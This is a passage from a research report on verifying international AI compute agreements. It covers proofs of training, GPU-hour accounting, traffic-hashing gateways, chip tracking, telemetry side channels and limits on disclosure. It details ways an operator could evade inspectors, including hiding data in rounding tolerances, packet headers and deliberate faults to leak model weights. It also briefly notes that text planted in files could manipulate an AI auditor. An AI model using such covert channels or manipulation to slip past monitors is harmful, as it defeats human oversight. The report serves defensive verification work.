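2. At each step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer, while a tap hashes the traffic between servers.
3. The inspector picks a step. The operator loads the saved weights and repeats that step on its own GPUs.
4. The operator proves that the repeated values match the earlier hashes, and that a random sample of the arithmetic is correct.

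The design could take far less computation than earlier methods because nobody has to prove the whole step. The operator does the re-run, so the inspector doesn't need a trusted cluster. The inspector still has to trust the taps, because without them the operator could invent consistent hashes for a run that never happened.

The low cost is mostly a target so far.

| Part of the design | Reported result | Estimate for a 405-billion-parameter model |
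|---|---|---|
| Fixing the order of arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% slower, on a 7-billion-parameter model | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | 1.6–3.3% slower, with a simple version | 0.5–1.5%, with better software |
| Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps | None | 81 TB, under 0.1% of the training budget |
| Total cost during training | None | About 2–10% |

With the reported figures for hashing, the total would be about 3 to 12%. None of these figures includes the overhead of producing the proofs. The estimate also leaves out the overhead of splitting layers across GPUs, for which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest custom software. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models like Maverick that use only some of their weights for each token. They list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about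 36 months, or until mid-2029.

### Whether to start with inference or training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to start with pretraining. They argue that it is the largest single block of training compute and that every later version of a model depends on it, so nothing built on an unverified pretraining run can be fully verified. An agreement that allows training below a threshold would need some way to check training.

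Verification could start with inference, because the tools for it are closer to ready and a pause may need little else. If an agreement stopped all large training runs, most of the permitted AI work would be inference. Inspectors could verify that work and treat any large block of unexplained GPU time as suspicious, without repeating any training steps. *Mechanisms* also suggests limiting the network connections between groups of chips so that they can carry text but not gradients, and developing chips that can only do inference.

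Reinforcement learning is a serious problem for an inference-only system. The 4.72 million GPU-hours of rollouts in the earlier example are real inference, so every reply could pass a FlashProve check while the operator used the replies to train a new model. The commitments might reveal this training, because the operator would have to commit to each of the run's roughly 3,460 versions of the weights. An agreement could limit how often a service may change its weights and require the operator to explain each change.

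Inference is the better place to start for a pause that might begin soon, because FlashProve already works on a 400-billion-parameter model and re-runs of inference can match the original exactly. An agreement that permitted some training would have to rely on repeating segments of the training and on a trusted cluster until proofs of training were ready.

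## Computing that never appears in the job log

Re-runs and zero-knowledge proofs can test only work that the operator has declared. If the operator never logs a training run, an inspector working from the log will miss it, even if they check every entry.

A log can be incomplete even if every entry in it is true. Suppose a cluster ran 1,000 jobs and its log accurately lists 999 of them. All 999 would pass inspection, but the missing job could be the one that trained a prohibited model. The inspector needs evidence from outside the log to find it.

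*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies incompleteness as the main limitation of cloud providers' records, which leave out privately owned clusters and don't show a customer's total computing across providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes twice-yearly audits of how much computing each cloud customer receives, based on allocation logs, billing records and usage figures. Providers would probably need to share information to catch customers who split their work between them. Billing records are useful evidence about tenants because a provider wants payment for every hour, but an operator doesn't bill itself for its own training run.

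### Ordinary ways around a scheduler

Even an honest operator's cluster does some work that the scheduler doesn't record properly. The table lists common cases, how each would appear in the scheduler's totals, and what might reveal it.

| What happens | How the scheduler counts the time | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer logs in to a server and starts a program by hand | Idle | A busy GPU with no matching job |
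| Technicians run tests on a server under maintenance | Downtime | GPU activity that doesn't fit the repair record |
| Kubernetes runs services on machines that Slurm also lists | Idle or down | Kubernetes' own records |
| A team reserves 500 GPUs for a month and runs many tasks on them | One block of allocated time | Logs kept by the team's own software |
| New servers start work before staff add them to the inventory | Not at all | A physical count or purchase records |

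Slurm can produce a utilization report that appears to give a full account of how a cluster was used. *sreport*, the tool's manual from Slurm's developer SchedMD, lists five categories of cluster time: allocated, down, planned down, planned and idle. "Planned" covers time when servers are free but can't yet start any of the waiting jobs. Idle time is calculated by subtracting the other categories from the total, so the columns add up even if somebody ran a program outside Slurm.

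*Determining Cluster Usage Rate* (Nielsen, 2021) includes one day's report from a cluster called Niflheim, with 98.22% of processor time allocated, 0.11% down, none idle and 1.67% reserved. The total of exactly 100% confirms that Slurm's arithmetic is consistent, but not that the log is complete.

Many clusters are much less busy. A mailing-list thread, *sreport syntax for TRES/GPU usage*, includes a usage report covering more than a year. Jobs held about 50% of the GPU time, and GPUs were down for 3.6% of it. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the remaining 46% would be 3.3 million GPU-hours a month with no job attached.

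Reservations can also distort the totals. SchedMD explains that an active reservation normally counts as allocated time and that Slurm divides its unused hours evenly among the accounts with access. A project can therefore appear to have used GPUs that it didn't. Time in a maintenance reservation usually counts as planned downtime. If staff remove a server from the cluster, the total no longer includes it, so the percentages can look normal even if the server is still running somewhere else.

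Many supercomputing centers let users log in to a server only while they have a job there. Staff can also compare job records with readings from the servers, using tools such as Open XDMoD, to look for activity that doesn't match any job. They can check the scheduler's list of machines against purchase records and a physical count. An inspector could use the same methods but would have to collect some of the evidence independently, because the operator could alter both the records and the data used to check them.

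### The compute accounting equation

Compute accounting starts with the GPUs an operator has and tries to explain every hour:

$$N \times T = W + I + D + U$$

Here $N$ is the number of installed GPUs, $T$ is the length of the period in hours, $W$ is declared work, $I$ is idle time, $D$ is downtime and $U$ is the unexplained remainder. The inspector has to measure idle time and downtime directly, because $U$ will always be close to zero if they accept Slurm's figure for idle time. Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with electricity meters on the equipment that supplies each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras.

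Suppose a cluster has 10,000 GPUs and the inspector examines 30 days, or 720 hours. The total is 7.2 million GPU-hours.

| Use of the GPUs | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work | 6,000,000 | 83.3% |
| Idle time confirmed by meters | 540,000 | 7.5% |
| Downtime confirmed by meters and repair records | 300,000 | 4.2% |
| Unexplained remainder | 360,000 | 5.0% |

The remainder is equivalent to 500 GPUs running all month. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, they could perform

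$$360{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 5 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations.}$$

Whether unlogged computing matters depends on the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, sets some of the lowest limits. *How to Catch a GPU* compares these limits with those in three other proposals, and Kimpson and colleagues mention a former US reporting rule.

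| Training operations | Rule or proposal | Share of the cluster's GPU-hours needed to reach it in 30 days | Time to reach it with a 5% remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | Monitoring begins under the proposed treaty | 0.1% | 14 hours |
| $10^{23}$ | European Commission's guide figure for a general-purpose model | 1% | 6 days |
| $10^{24}$ | Ban under the proposed treaty | 10% | 58 days |
| $10^{25}$ | Ban under another proposal | 96% | 19 months |
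| $10^{26}$ | Former US reporting rule | More than the cluster has | 16 years |
| $10^{27}$ | Ban under the other two proposals | More than the cluster has | About 160 years |

A 5% remainder would be a serious problem under the proposed treaty but almost irrelevant to a ban at $10^{27}$. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the times in the last column would be a tenth as long. The inspector also needs to keep a running total of the remainder, because an operator could train for two months and stay at 5% in each month.

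Missing hours made up of thousands of two-minute gaps between jobs would be nearly useless for training a large model, but if the same 500 GPUs are unaccounted for every day, the inspector should find out what they are doing.

### Declared jobs that overstate their needs

An operator could bring the remainder down to zero by overstating how much computing a declared job needed. If the job needed 2 million GPU-hours and the operator claims 3 million, the equation balances and leaves a million GPU-hours for undeclared work. Checking the job's results won't necessarily expose this, because the declared model may be genuine.

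Baker and colleagues respond by giving the operator credit only for the time that an efficient version of the job would take:

$$\text{GPU-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per GPU-hour} \times \text{best achievable utilization}}$$

For example, suppose the operator says it used 3 million H100 GPU-hours to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 8.6 trillion tokens. That training takes about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and an H100's peak is about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations per hour, so the claim implies a utilization of 33%. If the inspector thinks 40% was achievable, the job accounts for only 2.5 million GPU-hours. At 50%, which Baker and colleagues describe as common for AI training, it accounts for 2 million.

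The difference between those two estimates is 500,000 GPU-hours, more than the whole 5% remainder in the earlier example. The estimate of best achievable utilization is therefore one of the most important numbers in the inspection, and it is hard to get right. Baker and colleagues note that utilization ranges from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. An inspector could base the estimate on results from similar jobs and refine it by modeling the cluster, but considerable uncertainty might remain.

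If the inspector underestimates how fast the declared work can run, a skilled operator can finish early and use the spare time for work it doesn't log. If the inspector overestimates the speed, an honest operator with slower software can't account for all of its computing time. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could help such an operator improve its software, perhaps for payment. That might be reasonable between allies, but rival states could object to sharing methods that also make training cheaper.

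They also discuss an alternative that estimates the operations the hardware performed and limits how many of them can be repeated calculations. This suits inference better than training, where programs often repeat calculations to save memory. The inspector could instead check whether each hour's physical signature, such as its pattern of power use, matches the declared work, but an operator might find a way to compress a job into fewer hours while keeping the same signature.

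Besides padding its code with useless calculations, an operator could submit the same job several times after running it once. The inspector could look for near-duplicates and expect the operator to reuse stored results. The operator could also predict a large model's replies with a program that needs less compute, then declare that the large model produced them. Requiring the operator to provide the large model's intermediate values would make this harder.

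Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden work a power meter could miss, but they assume that all the declared work ran. That assumption would be false if jobs were overstated, so an inspector needs the re-runs described earlier as well as the meter, and should time the re-runs.

### Work that has nothing to do with AI

Climate models and other simulations are hard to account for because the $6ND$ formula doesn't apply to them and their normal utilization varies widely. Suppose 1.2 million of the 6 million declared GPU-hours went to simulations, and the inspector can estimate the compute they needed only to within 30%. The uncertainty is then 360,000 GPU-hours, as large as the unexplained remainder. Physical sensors may not resolve it, since the monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* couldn't distinguish hidden training from non-AI work.

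Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with this work:

- **Move it elsewhere.** The operator could run it on ordinary processors or chips that aren't specialized for AI.
- **Replace it with a neural network.** The inspector could then check it like other AI work.
- **Repeat part of it.** For a simulation, the inspector could rerun the steps between two saved states. For a program that tests millions of possible drugs, they could recheck a random sample.
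- **Check the answer directly.** The result of cryptocurrency mining, for instance, is much easier to verify than to produce.
- **Inspect it openly.** If neither the code nor the data is sensitive, the operator can simply show them.

Moving the simulations to other machines would simplify the accounting most, but many run much faster on GPUs, and their owners would have to pay for the other machines. Partial re-runs look more practical for large simulations, which already save their state regularly, but the inspector would still have to judge how fast the simulation should have run. The purpose of the work can also be a clue. Baker and colleagues point out that a major AI company claiming to spend $1 billion on weather simulation would look suspicious.

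### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the boundary

The accounting equation tries to find undeclared computing. Cankaya and colleagues' design for hashing traffic at the edge of a data center tries to make it less useful by stopping the results from leaving without a record. Their gateway would sit at a point where incoming traffic has already been decrypted. For outgoing traffic, it would work roughly like this:

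1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message. When a data center opens a connection, its choice of port number alone could carry about 15 bits.
2. The replacement values come from random numbers that both sides help to generate. Each side commits to its number before either reveals one, so neither can control the result.
3. The gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule, because small changes in timing could also carry a message.
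4. It hashes the contents for later spot checks. When the inspector picks a hash, the operator supplies the stored prompts and replies behind it, and a separate cluster checks that the declared model produces those replies.

An operator that sent out a secretly trained model would have to explain the traffic or disguise it. Storing the data needed to answer later questions seems affordable. For 100,000 GPUs generating 200 million tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the operator would store at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost around €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data center.

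The design assumes that data has no other way out, such as a hidden cable, a radio transmitter or a person carrying disks. It also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, so an operator could hide instructions to a secret program in ordinary-looking prompts.

The largest known gap is in the replies. The inspector has to tolerate small rounding differences in re-runs, and an operator could use that tolerance to hide data in the replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens per second, that would be 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

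At the same rate per GPU, the 10,000-GPU cluster could leak 2 megabits per second. Leaking the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would then take about six and a half days. These are worst cases that assume the operator controls every reply and keeps every GPU busy serving. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. An operator could also hide data in fake hardware failures by choosing where each reply breaks off, but at a normal failure rate this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

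No one has reported a hardware prototype of the whole gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-center link carries 100,000. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans headers at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Even a perfect gateway wouldn't stop an operator from using a secret model inside the building. The model could spend a month on a research problem and produce a one-page answer, which is far easier to smuggle out than its weights. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say it requires separate checks on how the cluster uses its computing power.

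### Counting chips and finding unknown clusters

All the methods so far assume that the inspector knows how many GPUs there are. If the 10,000-GPU cluster really has 10,500, the equation can balance while the extra 500 do another 360,000 GPU-hours of work each month. Inspectors could expose this by taking an inventory of the chips, recording their identities and using cameras to check that none leave or arrive unannounced. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking a building's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

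No log, meter or gateway at a known cluster can reveal a separate building that the inspector doesn't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers, partly because only a few companies make advanced chips. Tracking is harder for chips that have already been sold.

*How to Catch a GPU* cites data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It estimates that owners could be found for many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. A cluster of that size uses about 10 megawatts, which is close to the smallest site that satellite images can reliably reveal. In one test, an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four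 smaller ones.

Computing would be harder to find if an operator deliberately hid it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors can't rule out hidden sites with computing power equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. An operator might put one underwater, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether such a site could be large enough to train a frontier model. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that training across several data centers will become almost as efficient as training in one, so an agreement would have to cover small data centers too.

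### What employees could reveal

An engineer who has spent two months on a training run could notice that it was missing from the declared list, which a sensor can't do. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors let employees check the declarations related to their own work. The operator would regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the inspector. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a longer visit wouldn't give a whistleblower away.

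Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. For an unlogged run on a known cluster, the most likely witnesses would be the engineers, the managers who approved it and the staff who run the machines. A secret facility would also need builders, maintenance workers and suppliers. The proposed superintelligence treaty also names cooling technicians, and suggests sting operations to catch people who try to buy unmonitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring.

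Interviews could help even if nobody decides to report a violation. An inspector might ask several engineers separately what they ran in a particular week and compare their answers with the log. To hide a job missing from the log, the engineers would have to agree on a false story in enough detail to stay consistent under unexpected questions. Interviews need no new technology, so inspectors could start them sooner than they could install new hardware.

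It is hard to know how often these methods would work. An operator could restrict a secret run to a small, loyal group and tell everyone else that the machines were down for repairs. Employees might also invent allegations to earn a reward, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report. They warn that AI could reduce the number of engineers needed, leaving fewer potential witnesses. This would weaken these methods most for an unlogged run on an existing cluster, because a secret facility would still need people to build and maintain it.

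## What the records reveal and how disclosure can be limited

Even an honest operator may have good reasons to withhold its records. The inspector might work for a rival government, and the cluster might be doing secret work as well as serving ordinary customers. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for such work, and that a treaty might have to cover it. If inspections reveal too much, states may refuse to accept them.

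### What each record exposes

| Record | What an inspector learns about the workload type | What a competitor or intelligence service could also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Size and duration of each job, and whether its servers start and stop together | Project names, customers, start dates, total capacity, daily demand for a service |
| Framework settings | Whether the program has training settings, and roughly how many operations it needs | Number and size of layers, amount of training data, planned length of the run |
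| Code | Whether the program calculates gradients and updates weights | Training methods, new model designs, custom kernels |
| Checkpoints | Whether the weights change and whether an optimizer state exists | The model itself, or its approximate size from the file sizes alone |
| Profiler traces and counters | Backward passes, weight updates and exchanges of gradients | Types and sizes of layers, how the model is split across GPUs, sometimes clues about users' prompts |
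| Telemetry | Whether the GPU is probably training | Sometimes the model's family and size, when runs start and stop, how busy a service is |

Code and checkpoints are the most sensitive because a rival could use them directly. Someone who copied the final checkpoint would have the model without paying to train it.

The less sensitive records reveal more when combined. The settings for the sixty-day job would show that it has about 1.3 million training steps, and power readings could show that each step takes four seconds. Anyone with both could calculate when the run would end and guess when the company would release the model.

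### Whether telemetry is content-agnostic

Rahman and Tajdari call the nine NVML readings "content-agnostic" because their monitor doesn't access model weights, training data, hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers) or the program's logic. This is true of what the monitor reads, but someone might still be able to infer some of these things from the readings.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested whether power and temperature readings can reveal what model a GPU is running. They took the readings with nvidia-smi, a standard tool that doesn't require administrator rights. On a consumer GPU, power rose in steps as a translation model generated words, and models with more layers produced more steps. On a data-center GPU, they recorded each model 100 times, for 120 seconds at seven readings per second. A neural network trained on 80% of these recordings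 identified the model's family with 95% accuracy for language models and 91% for vision models. It classified hyperparameters, such as the numbers of layers and attention heads, with 100% accuracy.

This information was enough to help an attacker. Chaudhuri and colleagues used it to build a substitute for a vision model, and inputs designed to fool the substitute also fooled the original more than 93% of the time.

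The attack would probably be harder against a frontier model. The neural network only had to choose among candidates it had already seen, the language models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and each ran on one GPU. But an inspector would have far more data. Each recording had 840 readings per sensor, while Rahman and Tajdari's slower monitor would collect about 5.2 million per sensor from every GPU in the sixty-day job.

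Some researchers want telemetry to reveal a model's size. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an automated inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from the AI model Claude. In a demonstration, the inspector used telemetry to classify the type of workload and the size of the model. A competitor with the same readings could also infer both.

An inspector's own sensor might reveal even more. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment by Maia and colleagues, in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed a neural network's structure. Gargiulo's current probe takes readings far more often than NVML, so it may also pick up details that NVML misses.

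Telemetry therefore reveals much less than code or checkpoints, but it is not fully "content-agnostic". NVIDIA responded to *Energon* by saying that operators should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses. Under an agreement, inspectors might most want to monitor those same uses.

Profiler data is more revealing. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) describes a way to recover a network's layers, their sizes and the connections between them from how long its kernels run and how they use memory. This takes some work because the same layer can run as different kernels. For one common type of layer, NVIDIA's library selects one of seven methods at run time.

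Counters can also expose information about users. Many large models are divided into "experts", and each token goes to only a few of them, depending partly on the text. On a GPU, the number of threads a kernel uses shows how many tokens each expert received. *MoEcho* (2025) presents attacks on users' privacy that obtain this information from counters in NVIDIA's Nsight profiler.

### Ways to disclose less

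The simplest protection is to make the records less detailed. An operator could report GPU-hours by month instead of by job, or run Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on site and share only its classifications. But less detailed records can still reveal confidential information. *InferNet* (2023) describes how to infer a network's design from a profiler summary that omits the order in which the kernels ran.

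Delaying the records would help hide a project's timing. The operator could hand over hashes immediately and the records months later, after it had released the model. But with a delay of sixty days, an illegal sixty-day run would be over before the inspector saw the first record.

Inspectors could also read the records on site and take away only their conclusions. This works well for code, which is hard to memorize in bulk, but an expert could still remember an important idea. Baker and colleagues think tests run by people pose more confidentiality problems than fixed, automated ones.

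A third party could hold or examine the records, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear materials. Harack and colleagues suggest a data center that both sides have verified, possibly in a neutral location. One shared site would be easier to guard than many small ones, but the operator would have to send its secrets there.

The strictest option is to let only an agreed yes-or-no answer leave the building. One precedent is CIVET, a nuclear inspection system that measures radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. Its hardware is simple enough for both sides to examine, and they develop the software together.

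*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) applies a similar idea to private files. An AI auditor reads the files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Another AI system breaks the inspector's broad question into smaller ones that the auditor can answer this way. The method depends on trusted hardware, which rival states may not have, and text planted in the files might manipulate the auditor.

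Even yes-or-no answers can together reveal exact details. Seven well-chosen questions are enough to find any whole number from 1 to 128, such as a model's number of layers. *Agentic Witnessing* therefore suggests that the operator could approve each question in advance. But Baker and colleagues point out that an operator who knows the tests may find it easier to cheat on them.

More answers can also leak more information. A million of them could carry up to 125 kilobytes, and Baker and colleagues warn that outputs measured in kilobytes could leak an algorithm or small amounts of training data. Copying the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than a trillion answers. Combining a large batch of checks into one verdict would leak far less than answering each check separately.

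### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for inspecting a site without exposing all its secrets. If one member state suspects another of a violation, it can request a challenge inspection. The inspectors and the host then negotiate how much access to give to each part of the site, an arrangement called managed access. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the Convention's Verification Annex allows the host to:

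- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover sensitive displays and equipment, including computers;
- log off computer systems;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present;
- ask inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of the buildings to enter;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation.

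Two of these rules would transfer easily to AI. Restricted sample analysis gives a yes-or-no answer, and letting inspectors choose some of the buildings resembles spot checks of a job log. Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose, because the inspectors have come to check them. The rules are also untested in practice, since according to Baker and colleagues, nobody has ever conducted a challenge inspection.

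### Checking records that stay with the operator

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya) describes a design that would let an inspector check detailed records without reading them. The design is meant to prevent confidential data from leaving the facility, even in encrypted form.

Suppose a customer sends a prompt to the chat assistant in Record B. The prompt and the reply cross a network link fitted with the inspector's tap. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without identifying where files begin or end. It sends out only the hashes, leaving out timestamps because their last digits could carry a hidden message. The operator forwards the hashes through its own equipment, which removes any signal hidden in the light or the timing. The operator also recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing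 else.

Both sides store the hashes, but only the operator keeps the traffic. The operator also writes a private manifest that describes the traffic in detail, including the tokens in each reply. It can also give the inspector a public manifest with general labels, such as "reply to a prompt" or "file download", which would help the inspector choose what to check.

The check can happen much later, and in the version Cankaya prefers it has seven steps:

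1. The inspector randomly selects some hashes and sends the request over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the software version and batch size.
3. Computers in an isolated room inside the operator's facility reassemble the files and compare them with the hashes and the manifest.
4. They repeat the declared computation.
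5. They check whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the operator used an approved model.
6. They compare their verdicts and release nothing unless they agree.
7. The result goes to both sides. If everything is in order, it might contain only the hashes that the inspector selected. If not, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The room would have at least three small clusters with different hardware and software: one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Together they might fill only three server racks. Each side could repeat a computation quickly on ordinary AI chips that it doesn't fully trust. These chips would get the inputs but not the claimed result, so a compromised chip couldn't copy the answer.

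A check can end early for three reasons. If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, the check fails. If the repeated computation gives a different result, both sides investigate. If the computers disagree with each other, no result leaves the room and the disagreement leads to an investigation.

The design is still a working draft, and it suits inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model on its own, so a tap on its outside link would capture the prompts and replies. For training, the monitored boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster, because otherwise the inspector would need taps on the much faster internal links.

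### Leaks through deliberate faults

The inspector's computer in the isolated room has access to the operator's secrets and could leak them through deliberate errors. If it gives a wrong verdict, the computers' verdicts don't match and no result comes out. The inspector outside learns one bit of information from the missing result, such as whether a particular digit of a secret is 0 or 1.

Since some faults are honest, Cankaya suggests a fault budget, an agreed rate above which the two sides would treat them as suspicious.

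The fault budget would have to be very small. Suppose it allows ten faults in a month with 300 checks. Cankaya counts one bit for each deliberate fault, or ten in all. But if the inspector can see which checks failed, the choice of ten out of 300 could carry about 60 bits. A compromised computer could then leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four months. If the room reported only the total number of faults each month, at most about 3.5 bits a month could leak.

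### How much detail inspectors need

Researchers disagree about whether such detailed records are worth the risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the need for code access a "major downside" of checking a registry of each chip's work, and suggests that AI code could become as sensitive to a government as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Even that degree of sensitivity may not rule out disclosure, because the United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as Baker and colleagues note. But unlike a base's location, which doesn't help a rival build a weapon, AI code could help a rival build a model.

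*Mechanisms* favors methods that reveal less, especially its proposed limits on network connections, which could apply to groups of perhaps 128 chips. Inspectors could check the connections with cameras and site visits, without reading any code. But the limits might also rule out serving images or video, and new training methods might get around them.

Cankaya argues that coarse totals, such as a model's training operations or the share of computing spent on inference, aren't enough to catch secret AI work. They are of little use for checking whether an operator has followed rules on which models it may use, or has used a permitted model for fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, but asks readers whether this is "trying too much". Baker and colleagues also consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse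 for most of the rules they studied, though still useful as a supplement.

Much of this disagreement arises because the sides have different rules in mind. Restricted networks and coarse records are the better starting point for enforcing a limit on large training runs, because they expose less information and need less new technology. Inspectors would need to check individual prompts and replies to enforce a rule about how people use a model, since power readings can't show whether a reply helped someone commit fraud.

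The two sides also disagree about whether an isolated room could keep code secret. *Mechanisms* accepts that a trusted data center could in principle give short answers without revealing the code, but expects practical security problems. Cankaya thinks that redundant computers and physical guards could solve them. Experts would have to attack a working version to find out who is right.

Interviews with experts can't settle the question either. Baker and colleagues conducted 18 interviews with specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. They asked the specialists to find errors and omissions in the study's findings or to answer narrower technical questions, such as how much confidential computing would slow down a large AI job.

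But the interviews don't measure how common a view is among experts. Baker and colleagues found people through their professional networks, their reading and recommendations from earlier interviewees, and varied the questions to suit each person. Their published list has no question about how much a company or government would be willing to disclose.

Pilot projects could provide better evidence of that. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, using confidential computing. However, all the participants chose to take part, which a rival state under suspicion might not do.
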